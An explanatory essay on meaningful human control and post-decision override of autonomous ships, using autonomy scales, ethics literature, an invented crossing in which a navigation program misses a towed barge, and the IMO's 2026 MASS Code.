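# Human override of unsupervised autonomous ships after the program has acted

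## How autonomous ships decide, and where a human can step in

An autonomous ship can operate, to varying degrees, without human interaction. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that writes the rules for shipping, calls it a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. On some of these ships, computers merge the radar and camera pictures for an officer who steers. On others, a program picks the course and moves the rudder while the nearest qualified person sits in an office ashore.

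The program is the autonomous navigation system, which navigates the ship without human intervention under specified conditions. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) splits it into a decision-making system and an action-taking system. A designer can require a human to approve a decision before the action-taking system carries it out, or let the system act without approval.

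The person who can step in often works in a remote operations centre, where people can operate some or all of a ship's functions from a distance. Rødseth, Nordahl and Hoem describe two ways of working there in *Characterization of autonomy in merchant ships*. In supervisory control, the operator monitors several ships and occasionally adjusts a speed or a track. In remote control, the operator sends commands directly to one ship, for instance because its automation cannot cope alone. These jobs are quite different, and one person may have to switch between them at short notice.

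The master is the one person who legally commands a ship at a given time, and on an autonomous ship the master may be on board or ashore. In *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) found a fair degree of agreement among lawyers that the law could eventually allow a master in a remote centre, and even less doubt that every ship needs a master somewhere, with some measure of control. Masters have never had to make every decision in person. On a conventional ship, an officer keeps the watch while the master sleeps, under orders to call the master when in doubt. A program can also keep the watch, but it calls the master only in situations its makers foresaw.

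Autonomous ships follow the same traffic rules as fishing boats, ferries and tankers, the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972 (COLREG). When two power-driven vessels cross and risk colliding, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side is the give-way vessel. It must keep clear and should avoid passing ahead. It has to move early, and by enough that the other crew can see the change. The other vessel holds its course and speed so that its movements stay predictable. It may act once the give-way vessel is clearly not keeping clear, and must act when the give-way vessel alone can no longer prevent a collision. COLREG also requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out, by sight and hearing, at all times. Its drafters wrote it for people, and parts of it depend on phrases such as "good seamanship" that are hard to turn into code.

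### One crossing, step by step

In this invented example, an autonomous cargo ship with nobody on board is heading north at 12 knots on a clear night in open water. Ashore, one remote operator is responsible for this ship and five others, and is busy with one of the others. Six ships is the maximum load that Rødseth and Wennersberg take from an earlier research project called MUNIN. Six nautical miles away, about 27 degrees off the starboard bow, a tug is heading west at 6 knots. It is towing a loaded barge, which sits low in the water about 900 metres behind it. If neither vessel changes course or speed, the ship and the tug will meet in 27 minutes.

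The program begins by sensing what is around the ship. Radar gives it the tug's range and bearing, the tug's radio broadcast confirms its identity and course, and later a camera picks up the tug's lights. The barge returns only a weak, intermittent echo among those from the waves, and the program filters it out as clutter.

Next the program classifies what it has found. The tug is showing three white lights in a vertical line, which under COLREG means a tow longer than 200 metres. A watch officer with binoculars would know at once to look for something behind the tug. The program merges the three lights into one and labels the contact a single small power-driven vessel.

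The program then correctly predicts that the ship is on a collision course with the tug, because the bearing to the tug stays constant while the distance shrinks.

The fourth step is to choose a manoeuvre. The tug is to starboard, so the autonomous ship must give way. The program compares possible tracks and selects one. At three miles, the ship will turn 30 degrees to starboard, hold that heading for about four and a half minutes, then return to north and pass half a nautical mile behind the tug. This would be a good manoeuvre for a tug on its own, because it is early, the tug's crew can see it, and it passes astern.

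Finally, at three miles, the program turns the ship to starboard. The planned course passes half a nautical mile (926 metres) behind the tug and will take the ship into the barge about fourteen minutes later. Anyone who knew about the barge could easily prevent the collision by holding the starboard heading for about nine minutes instead of four and a half, which would take the ship a full mile behind the tug and well clear of the tow. These figures ignore the time the ship needs to turn onto each new heading.

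No alarm sounds, because every quantity the program checks is within its limits. This kind of mistake is a silent error, a wrong decision or false picture of the surroundings that triggers no alarm.

### Three places for a human

Under prior approval, the program chooses a turn, shows it to the operator, and waits for approval before steering. This gives the operator a chance to look at the camera picture and ask what the three lights are. But if the operator is busy and does not answer, the ship holds its course towards the tug at 12 knots. This is a serious argument for letting a program act first in any encounter where holding course is itself dangerous.

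A veto window is a fixed time in which a human may stop a decision before the program carries it out. For example, the program might announce a turn, wait sixty seconds, and then move the rudder unless someone objects. The ship can therefore turn even if the operator is absent. But a human can prevent a bad turn only by checking the right information and objecting within those sixty seconds.

Post-decision override begins once the rudder has moved. The operator can take control at any moment in the following fourteen minutes, and the correction is easy for the first several. But the operator starts from a changed situation, because the ship has altered its heading and the tug's crew, who saw it turn, may be relying on the manoeuvre they think it is making.

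If the human does nothing, the ship makes the turn under a veto window or an override, but not under prior approval. The veto window and the override therefore have the same result when the operator is looking elsewhere.

### Where acting first begins

Engineers and regulators have published many scales of autonomy. The scales differ on the point at which a program may act before a human agrees, and some hardly define that point.

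The best-known scale of shared control between humans and computers dates from 1978, when Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out ten levels. At level 5 the computer carries out its chosen action if the human approves. At level 6 it tells the human early enough for them to stop the action. At level 7 it does the whole job and then reports what it did. At level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all.

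Prior approval therefore sits at level 5, the veto window at level 6, and post-decision override at level 7 and above. Rødseth and Wennersberg likewise consider the human effectively in control up to level 6 and the automation in control from level 7. This seems right about who has authority, but it is less reliable as a description of what happens in practice, because a veto window works exactly like level 7 when nobody is there to use it.

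Lloyd's Register, a British classification society (a private body that sets technical standards for ships and certifies them), introduced a scale of ship autonomy in July 2016. It runs from AL 0, with no autonomous functions, to AL 6. From about AL 4, the system acts on its own decisions while a human supervises and can intercede. People rarely supervise operation at AL 5 and do not supervise it at all at AL 6. The top levels therefore differ in how often people supervise a system that can already act on its own decisions. Maritime Professional's *LR Defines 'Autonomy Levels' for Ship Design and Operation* (2016) reports that the announcement described AL 6 as a fully autonomous ship with "no access required during a mission". That wording does not specify whether a human could get access if they wanted it.

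DNV, a Norwegian classification society, applies similar categories separately to functions such as navigation and engineering. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* explains them. With decision support, the system advises and a human decides what to do. With supervised autonomy, the system decides and acts without waiting for acknowledgement, but an operator is informed of its planned actions in real time and can stop or override it. With full autonomy, a human intervenes only in exceptional circumstances. Supervised autonomy is therefore the first level at which the system acts without waiting for a human. Supervised and full autonomy differ in how much attention the human is paying. For the crossing with the tug, that difference matters more than the one between decision support and supervised autonomy, because under supervised autonomy an operator would have had the planned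 track on a screen before the rudder moved.

The IMO's four degrees are the hardest to use for this purpose because they don't rank ships by whether the program acts first. A degree one ship has automated processes and decision support, with seafarers on board. Degree two and three ships are remotely controlled, with seafarers on board only at degree two. A degree four ship is fully autonomous. The IMO's wording for degree one, which *Remote Control and Autonomous Shipping* reproduces, allows that some operations "may be automated and at times be unsupervised", provided seafarers on board are ready to take control. A program can therefore act with nobody watching on a degree one ship, while a degree three ship might do nothing without a command from shore.

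*Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a guide from the marine insurer West P&I, explains that the IMO drew up its degrees of autonomy to review how existing conventions would apply to such ships, and did not intend them for classifying ships in service. Whether seafarers were on board mattered a great deal for that review, because so many rules assume that they are. Lloyd's Register and DNV wanted to attach technical requirements to each level of their scales, while Sheridan and Verplank wanted to describe how a person and a computer divide up a decision. Rødseth noted in a 2018 paper in Lee and Rødseth's collection, *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, that designers of scales have different purposes and so give priority to different properties, which makes the results difficult to compare. A single number cannot show who decides,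 who is watching and where the people are, and each scale uses one of these as a proxy for the others.

Rødseth and Wennersberg go further and argue that ship autonomy should not be divided into levels. They consider automation autonomous if people can trust it to control a process without supervision under stated conditions, and not autonomous otherwise. Their example is an ordinary autopilot. It is autonomous when there are no obstacles ahead, because the operator can safely leave it alone. Near obstacles it is only automatic, because someone has to keep checking whether it is still safe. Connecting it to an anti-collision radar that alerts the operator in good time makes it autonomous again, although the autopilot itself does the same thing in all three cases.

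This view is a change for Rødseth, whose earlier paper with Nordahl and Hoem treated automation and autonomy as regions of a continuum and advised against separating them too sharply. The later view is more useful to a master or a regulator because it focuses on when people can stop watching the ship rather than on how autonomous the ship is. Its weak point is that the automation must detect changing conditions and alert the operator early enough for a safe takeover. In the crossing with the tug, the program would measure no change in conditions, so the ship would still count as autonomous when it reached the barge.

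### Unmanned, unsupervised, and beyond override

An autonomous ship is "unmanned" if no one is aboard, "unsupervised" if no one is watching when the program acts, and has "no override possible" if a human command can no longer take effect. Much confusion about autonomous ships comes from treating these three conditions as one, when any of them can hold without the others.

The word "unmanned" is ambiguous, and it does not mean the same as "autonomous." Rødseth and colleagues distinguish control positions that people staff continuously, those that may be left empty for periods while qualified crew remain aboard, and those for which the ship carries no qualified crew. A ship can combine any of these with any degree of autonomy. The American classification society ABS likewise warns against equating autonomous functions with unmanned operation. It divides decision-making into monitoring, analysis,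 decision and action, and calls a function autonomous when systems carry out all four stages, regardless of how many people are aboard.

A survey vessel with nobody on board may still be supervised, by a remote operator who watches every turn. A large cargo ship at night may have twenty people on board and none on the bridge, which makes it manned but unsupervised. A human can override the program in both cases. If the survey vessel loses its radio link, though, nobody on shore can override the program until the link returns, and the vessel has to operate on its own. On the cargo ship, an override can come too late to make a difference, even once someone has reached the controls.

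Humans keep authority over a ship that runs unsupervised. Someone may be on call or check in every hour, and has the right and the technical means to take over. On the night of the crossing, the remote operator could have stopped the ship from hitting the barge with one command, but had no reason to give it. The program reported a routine manoeuvre to avoid a small vessel, one of many in a week, and the operator also had the screens of five other ships to watch.

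The central difficulty with human control after the decision is that someone must first notice that something is wrong. Prior approval gives a human a set moment to examine the decision, even if they don't use it well, but an override does not. More powerful override controls don't help an operator who sees no reason to use them, and the errors that most need a human are often the ones the program cannot flag.

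### What sails today

Vessels with nobody on board are already at work, though most of them are small. *Autonomous sailing robot completes Atlantic crossing after 127 days* (Mason, 2026) reports that a 1.2-metre craft crossed the ocean without human intervention. A craft of that size can do little harm to anything it hits. According to *Autonomy Offshore* (Reiner, 2026), the commercial market is in uncrewed surface and underwater vehicles that survey seabeds, inspect pipelines and cables, and monitor offshore wind farms. Reiner describes large cargo ships crossing oceans without a crew as a longer-term regulatory and technical challenge.

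The Norwegian company Reach Subsea has gone further than most with larger uncrewed vessels. Fenstad (2026) reported in May, in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord*, that its first two now sail in the North Sea and in Australian waters. A company vice-president told Fenstad that they had to convince the authorities that their control was at least as good as on crewed vessels. One of the two, Reach Remote 1, is 24 metres long and is operated remotely, so we can infer very little from the absence of a crew about how much the program decides.

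Operators are automating cargo ships more cautiously. Krogness reported in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* in July 2026 that, while awaiting final approval, the electric ship Marit, built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, still carried two people who could take control. Krogness also described the system that Norwegian researchers and the manufacturer Kongsberg Maritime are developing for fleets of such ships. In normal operation, the crew ashore see only the most critical information, which lets them oversee several ships at once. When a ship runs into trouble, the system alerts them and their screens switch to a full view of it. If several ships have trouble together, another shore crew takes over some of them. These steps all start with an alert, so the tug and its barge would have stayed in the reduced view.

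Demonstrations continue alongside these services. In June 2026 an autonomous inland container vessel sailed through Rotterdam, Europe's largest port (The Maritime Executive, *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping*). In October the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai and the American defence company Anduril reported a first demonstration of an autonomous vessel for the US Navy (The Maritime Executive, *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*).

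The most likely next step for big ships on long voyages is to keep the crew aboard but leave the bridge unattended. *Learning to Swim* describes an earlier project, B0|BZERO, that aimed to leave the bridge of a crewed ship without a watch for eight hours. In June 2026, the Korean firm Polaris Shipping, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, its navigation-software affiliate Avikus, and ABS signed an agreement to study the same thing on a much larger vessel, a 325,000-tonne ore carrier belonging to Polaris. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* quotes Avikus co-chief executive Jaeho Kang, who expects this to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code. The IMO adopted the code, which covers the safety of autonomous ships, in May 2026, but it is not yet mandatory.

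MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) describes a project that is still a concept study. The bridge would be empty only under specific low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage. Avikus will define what the navigation system must do, the shipyard will work out the design changes to the vessel, and ABS will review safety and look for gaps against current rules. Polaris will supply operating data from its own ships, including crew response times, and wants to use such data to set a measurable boundary between human and automated operation.

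## What makes human control meaningful when no decision waits for approval

Polaris's planned boundary between human and automated operation does not settle how much control the humans should keep. A sufficient amount is commonly called "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. Writers on shipping have adopted the phrase, along with the disagreement about what it means.

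### From weapons to ships

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets after launch without further human intervention. Mandrioli, in *Autonomous Navigation and International Law*, traces the legal debate about human control over such weapons to 2013, when the campaign group Article 36 argued that people must control the use of weapons and answer for the consequences. A common requirement in automated warfare was only that an operator be involved somewhere in the steps leading to an attack. According to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023), critics judged this too loose because the operator may know little about the situation, have very little time, and tend to accept whatever the machine proposes. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude control by such an operator.

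People agreed on the phrase "meaningful human control" much faster than on what it meant. The campaign group Article 36 wanted human judgement and the ability to intervene in time. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, wanted a human to decide on each individual attack shortly before it begins. Mark Roorda thought no human had to take part at the moment of attack if commanders had properly followed NATO's targeting procedures before launching the weapon. For a ship, Asaro's position would require a human to approve every major manoeuvre in advance, while Roorda's would let the program act first.

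Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that the concept should apply outside warfare too, because transport accidents can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. Their example was the self-driving car. In *JIP Autonomous Shipping*, a study for the Dutch research organisation TNO, van den Broek (2019) used the phrase for the control that an operator ashore should be able to exercise over a ship. Wang, Cavalcante Siebert and van den Hoven (2020) then discussed the design of autonomous ships for safety, control and responsibility in *Autonomous Shipping Systems*.

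It is uncertain whether the law of the sea already requires meaningful human control. Mandrioli found no government or international organisation that had taken a position on the question, and therefore no emerging customary rule. Many existing rules, including COLREG, assume human involvement, and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea refers to the manning of ships. But Mandrioli reads these rules as means to safe navigation, which a machine might one day provide as well. States wrote them when no ship could sail without people, so inferring a duty of human control from that fact alone would be circular. Mandrioli finds the best legal basis for meaningful human control at sea in the rules about the master, because their purpose is to put a person in charge.

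The rules about the master don't settle how close the person in charge must be to a given manoeuvre. If only control on board counts, a ship steered from shore breaks the law. If control from anywhere counts, a remotely controlled ship is lawful, but a fully autonomous one with no human in charge is not. Some authors suggest that the programmer could count as the master, which would make even that ship lawful. Mandrioli objects that the principle would then exclude nothing, since every program has a programmer. The objection seems right, but the rules may require less than Mandrioli hopes, since a master asleep in a cabin is still in charge of the ship while taking no part in the watch officer's next turn.

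### What each account requires

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for ordinary human action. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is their own. A phobia can undermine the first requirement by leaving a person unable to act on good reasons, and brainwashing can undermine the second by making a person act on someone else's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process by which people act, and turn the two requirements into conditions called tracking and tracing.

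A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour varies with the relevant human reasons and with the facts that bear on them. The test for facts comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let *P* be a fact that matters, such as the presence of children near a target. Then:

- if *P* were true, the system would register *P*;
- if *P* were false, the system would not register *P*.

Both statements have to hold across a wide range of possible circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It was tracking the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the required reliability depend on the purpose, and they do not demand that it be perfect.

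The "system" here includes the machine, the people who work with it and the screens they use. The reasons can belong to designers, regulators or legislators rather than the operator, so a ship that obeyed COLREG against its operator's wishes could still be under human control.

Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be able to see that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. This understanding can come long before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive responsibly when the car crashes, but is still responsible because of the earlier decision to drink before driving.

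Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to an override. Modern aircraft have systems that steer them away from other aircraft, and pilots normally defer to these systems in split-second emergencies but can overrule them. If a pilot finds in an emergency that the cockpit does not allow the manoeuvre that would avoid a collision, the pilot may still be responsible because he or she failed to check this beforehand. No pilot can check everything alone, so engineers and inspectors share the burden, and designers have a duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty.

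Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask a narrower question, namely when a person who oversees a system actually reduces its risks. They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and give four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including that there is a risk and what would reduce it.
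- **Self-control:** the person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do the job properly.

Sterz and colleagues consider human oversight effective when the overseer is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. Causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. None of these four conditions requires a human to act before the machine does, and they count intervening during execution and reversing faulty decisions as forms of oversight. They deliberately leave "sufficient" vague. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that someone can disregard the ranking.

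Van den Broek distinguishes a ship's self-sufficiency, the range of conditions it can deal with, from its self-directedness, the range it has authority to deal with alone. A ship is dangerous when its authority exceeds its ability and underused when the reverse is true. Ability depends on the surroundings, so the same ship might be self-sufficient in mid-Atlantic but not among islands. An operator ashore therefore has to understand the waters around the ship and judge whether the program can cope with them.

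At what van den Broek calls the intervener stage, the system works alone 99.99 per cent of the time, and keeping the operator constantly aware of the ship is neither feasible nor worthwhile. The operator is doing something else and needs a prompt to return, such as odd behaviour by the ship, a warning that a sensor is working poorly, or a point on the route that someone marked in advance. Even then, van den Broek would rather not have the operator take the helm, because an operator who rarely steers loses the skill. The operator can instead make the decision that the program could not make and let the program carry it out.

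### The crossing, watched and unwatched

The crossing with the tug can serve as a test, using two versions in which the radio link works. In the watched version, the remote operator has the camera picture open as the program turns the ship, and recognises the tug's lights as the sign of a long tow. In the unwatched version, the operator is busy with another ship until the collision.

| Condition | Operator watching | Nobody watching |
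|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Met by ship and operator together | Not met where a tug has a tow |
| Tracing | Depends on what someone understood beforehand | The same |
| Causal power | Met until late in the manoeuvre | The same, but unused |
| Epistemic access | Met if the operator looks at the camera picture | Not met |
| Self-control | Met while attention lasts | Met, though the operator's attention is elsewhere |
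| Fitting intentions | Met | Met |
| Authority within the ship's ability | Not met, but the operator can compensate | Not met |

The program alone fails both versions of Nozick's test because it does not register the barge that is there. One miss would not prove much about its general reliability. But if it regularly merges the lights and filters out low barges, it cannot distinguish a tug with a tow from a tug on its own. A watching operator corrects this as part of the system, because the operator would hold the starboard heading if there were a tow and leave the program alone if there were not. When the operator looks away, the ship responds the same way to both kinds of tug.

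For most of the fourteen minutes, the absent operator still has causal power, because one command would save the barge. In the last seconds before impact, the ship can obey a command and still hit the barge. A command that late is not much better than the "pseudo-options" that Sterz and colleagues exclude, which only seem to let a person make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work.

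The operator has no way to know what is happening around the ship in the unwatched version, and could easily fail to know in the watched one. An operator who follows only the planned track on the screen sees what the program has recorded, a single small vessel that the ship will pass at half a mile.

Self-control is harder to judge. Sterz and colleagues show how a person can lose it with the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. The operator in the unwatched crossing, however, is alert, acts deliberately and attends to a different ship. On a strict reading, this operator has self-control but lacks the knowledge needed to apply it to the crossing. The company contributed a good deal to that lack of knowledge by assigning six ships to one person.

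Tracing doesn't depend on who is watching. The engineer who tuned the clutter filter may know that it removes low barges but assume that someone ashore always checks the camera. The master may accept responsibility for the ship but assume that the program recognises tows. Nobody would then have the full understanding that tracing requires, because each has only half of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and conclude that it leaves a responsibility gap, in which no human meets the usual conditions for blame for a harm. If the master had known about the filter, the turn would be traceable even if nobody in the centre had been watching.

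In van den Broek's terms, the ship had authority to manoeuvre around tugs without the ability to recognise what they were towing. A watching operator could make up for this by telling the program to pass a mile behind the tug and letting it steer. With nobody watching, none of van den Broek's prompts would call the operator back, because the sensors report no fault, the ship is following its plan, and nobody has marked this patch of open water in advance.

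The program acting first does not by itself make any condition for meaningful human control fail. On the unwatched crossing, no one person knows this particular situation, and without that knowledge the ship's responsiveness to the barge also fails.

### The case that full autonomy excludes control

Albrecht, Braun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain* that meaningful human control is incompatible with the highest levels of autonomy. Most of them work at the German Aerospace Center, and their article extends a 2024 conference paper.

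They argue that the main purpose of human control is to make sure that someone can fairly answer for what a machine does, and they consider control the only solution to that problem so far. It works by keeping an operator close to individual decisions. The operator must take a significant part in the decision and have the expertise to evaluate it.

Albrecht and colleagues compare three kinds of oversight from the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines. A human *in the loop* can intervene in every decision. A human *on the loop* can intervene during design and monitors the system while it runs. A human *in command* decides only when and how to use the system. They find that meaningful control fits best with a human in the loop and is still possible with a human on the loop where the ethical stakes are lower. They rule it out for a human in command, because no human controls the individual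 decisions after deployment.

The cargo ship is hard to place on this scale, but in practice it has a human in command, whatever its documents call the arrangement. Its operator has the authority and equipment to intervene in any manoeuvre, as a human in the loop would. But nobody monitors the ship during the crossing, and the only human choices that affect the turn are made earlier, such as the choice to send the ship to sea.

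Albrecht and colleagues argue that putting the human back into each decision does not help much, because really examining every decision sacrifices much of the performance that made autonomy attractive, while preserving that performance reduces the examination to rubber-stamping. Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight, can spoil even an expert's review. Review is harder at sea because bandwidth is scarce and an operator ashore cannot feel how the hull moves or hear an unusual vibration. Albrecht and colleagues concede that a remote centre without this information may still intervene meaningfully, but with a possible loss of safety.

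The dilemma is strongest for machines that must decide in fractions of a second, which a ship in open water rarely has to do. The program detected the tug at six miles and turned at three, more than thirteen minutes later. Once the camera had picked up the lights, a person could have studied them for a minute without delaying the ship. Such checks at sea mainly require more labour. Van den Broek expects companies to give each operator several ships to reduce costs, and an operator who studied every turn of every ship could not look after six. Control therefore does conflict with the benefits of autonomy, but a company can ease the conflict by hiring more operators.

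The disagreement is also partly about what "meaningful control" means. Albrecht and colleagues measure it by how directly an operator takes part in individual decisions, so a ship that decides everything alone is almost by definition not under meaningful control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that control in the moral sense requires a person to be close to the act in time or space. They would still ask whether the ship responds to the right reasons and whether anyone understood it well enough.

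Albrecht and colleagues think other safeguards can replace meaningful human control where a use raises no special ethical concerns and its risk is demonstrably low. They find it difficult to say what ethical barrier would remain in such cases. The 2024 version made this point about self-driving cars and aviation, and the 2025 version applies it to ships at the IMO's degree four. They quote the European guidelines, which call for more extensive testing and stricter governance where a human can exercise less oversight. They treat weapons differently, arguing that if responsibility for autonomous weapons is non-negotiable, then fully autonomous weapons are unjustified.

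This is a reasonable position, but a lot depends on whether a collision at sea counts as a special ethical concern. There may be people on the tug, and possibly on the barge. Albrecht and colleagues observe that better technical performance does not remove the risk that nobody can answer for a harm, and this applies as much to a very safe ship that hits a barge as to an unsafe one. They also note that an IMO working group wanted every autonomous ship to have a human master, on board or ashore, with the means to intervene when necessary. They think this keeps someone responsible only if the master is significantly involved in decisions, and the master of an unwatched ship is not involved in that way.

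A demonstration of safety would also have to cover errors that the program does not record. Until the collision, the cargo ship's log would show a correct and rather early manoeuvre to avoid a small vessel, so even thousands of hours of such logs would not establish that the program detects barges.

### Control before the ship sails

Other writers place human control earlier, in the design of the system, the limits on its use and the choice to deploy it. Roorda makes the plainest version of this argument about weapons, saying that commanders who follow the targeting procedures will use a weapon only where it behaves as they intend, and that they are clearly responsible if they use it elsewhere.

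Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the general idea but think Roorda trusts existing procedures too much. They cite Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia tribunal, on what a general would have to assess before launching an autonomous weapon. His list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that place, whether conditions call for closer supervision, whether staff could switch it off immediately, how robust its software is, and how well its operators are trained. The master of an autonomous ship would have to assess much the same things before departure, and a rule requiring that assessment can't guarantee that the master is able to make it.

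*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) explains why a system might be under control when nobody is operating it. On the tracking account, control depends mainly on how closely the machine's behaviour follows its controllers' reasons and aims, whereas engineers usually think of it as a causal link between a controller and a machine. Designers can improve that match by changing the surroundings as well as the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of separate lanes for automated cars that cannot safely deal with pedestrians and cyclists. The equivalent for an autonomous ship would be a route that avoids waters where tugs tow barges.

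*Safety by Design* (2026), a book edited by Johnsen, Alsos and colleagues, also argues for building control in from the start, but its aim differs from Roorda's. It presents meaningful human control as a framework in which people keep their authority, their awareness of the situation and their ability to intervene. Professor Alsos, quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Book Review*, says that safety "must be designed into the relationship between people, organizations and technology". Johnsen adds that removing people from the bridge will not in itself make ships safe, and that designers should begin with the work operators actually have to do. One reason to do this, according to Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, is that operators may step in less often as systems become more autonomous, but the cases left to them are likely to be harder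 and more urgent.

Roorda's preparation substitutes for a human at the moment of action, whereas Johnsen and colleagues want preparation that makes a human useful at that moment. On the cargo ship, their approach might mean a screen that shows the camera picture beside the program's label for each vessel, and a limit on how many ships one person looks after. These measures would have improved the odds on the night of the crossing, though the operator would still have had to look at the screen.

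Control exercised beforehand may not be control over the particular turn that hit the barge. Asaro would presumably say it isn't, since nobody decided on that turn. The examples that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use support the same conclusion, perhaps more than they intend. People who settle an important matter by tossing a coin have to accept responsibility for the result, but they don't control which side comes up. The drunk driver is to blame for the crash but wasn't in proper control of the car. Tracing can therefore establish who should be held responsible for the turn without establishing that anyone controlled it.

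Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that tracing is about more than finding someone to blame, because it requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes. A system must also satisfy tracking, and the case for control beforehand is much better on that condition. Suppose the company had decided that its ships must stay well clear of tows, and the program reliably turned more widely whenever it met one. That decision would then have shaped this turn, even though nobody was watching that night. It seems fair to call that control over the particular act.

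But this control works only if the program can recognise the facts the decision depends on. An instruction to call the operator whenever a tow is near would not have helped the barge, because the program had not recorded a tow.

Some limits avoid this weakness. The company could have made the ship pass at least a mile behind every crossing vessel, or kept it out of waters where tugs work. Either limit would have prevented the collision without relying on the program's ability to recognize hazards, but the ship would have had longer detours or fewer usable routes. To choose such a limit, someone has to suspect that the program may miss things, though they don't have to foresee this barge. If nobody suspects it, a limit can still prevent the accident by luck. Without such a limit, only someone who looks at what is actually in front of the ship can control the turn.

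## Which decisions the international code lets a ship act on first

Before a ship sails, its company can choose a different route to keep it clear of tugs and their tows. The MASS Code that IMO adopted lets an autonomous navigation system use or change a voyage plan only after the master has approved it. The Code does not require this approval for the turns a ship makes along the way to avoid a collision. The program may make those turns first, and a human may override them afterwards.

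### Status, scope and timetable

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory. Its provisions use the word "should", and each government decides whether to apply them to ships under its flag. IMO (2026) presents this voluntary period as a chance for governments to test the Code before it becomes binding under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety.

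The Code applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS and to the remote operations centres that serve them, but only where the flag state (the country whose flag the ship flies) considers the existing rules impracticable or insufficient. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships, and other government ships on non-commercial service. The U.S. Coast Guard gives the lower size limit as 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume, but IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable.

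Many of today's crewless vessels therefore fall outside the Code. The 24-metre Reach Remote 1 is almost certainly too small, and SOLAS generally covers international voyages, which excludes a ship like the Marit that only crosses the Oslofjord. The ore carrier on which Polaris hopes to leave the bridge empty would be well within the Code's scope.

IMO plans to start developing a mandatory version of the code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), several delegations thought this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead. The working group on autonomous ships conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept the date, while leaving open whether to revisit it.

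Before then, governments and companies are to report how the Code works in practice, in what IMO calls an experience-building phase. In May, the working group ran out of time to discuss how to organise this phase. The committee will take up the question at its next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026), so as of early December it had decided nothing further.

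### The route and the turn

The Code divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and carrying out the route. A company may automate any of these and leave the others to people.

Under the Code, the navigation system should be unable to use a voyage plan, or any change it makes to one, "without an approval, including verification of its correctness, by the master". If the program finds a better route around a storm at night, it has to wait for the master's approval. The committee decided in May that the Code did not yet need separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks, so it is unclear whether an officer or a remote operator could approve the new route while the master sleeps.

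This rule covers a system that receives a plan from someone else. For a system that writes its own plan, a neighbouring provision requires only that it present the plan in a form that lets the master approve it. A company could argue that approval is then optional, though it would be odd to require the master's approval for a plan drawn up by a person but not for one drawn up by a program.

The provisions on collision avoidance do not mention the master. The system should be able to follow COLREG. Its decisions to change course or speed should be timely, within safe operating limits and based on an assessment of the risk. Its action should not create another situation that poses an intolerable risk to the ship, other ships or the marine environment. The Code implies, but does not state outright, that a program may act before a human agrees, because it includes no approval step and its definition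 of an autonomous navigation system includes navigating without human intervention.

In the crossing with the tug, the program turned early and based the turn on an assessment of the risk, but it broke the last of these provisions by putting the ship on course for the barge. The program had no record of a barge, so according to its data the turn complied with that provision too.

The Code gives no reason for treating the two decisions differently. The reason is probably time, since a ship can wait in port while the master reads a plan but cannot safely wait in the middle of a crossing. Potential harm does not explain the difference, because a bad turn can sink a ship as easily as a bad route can.

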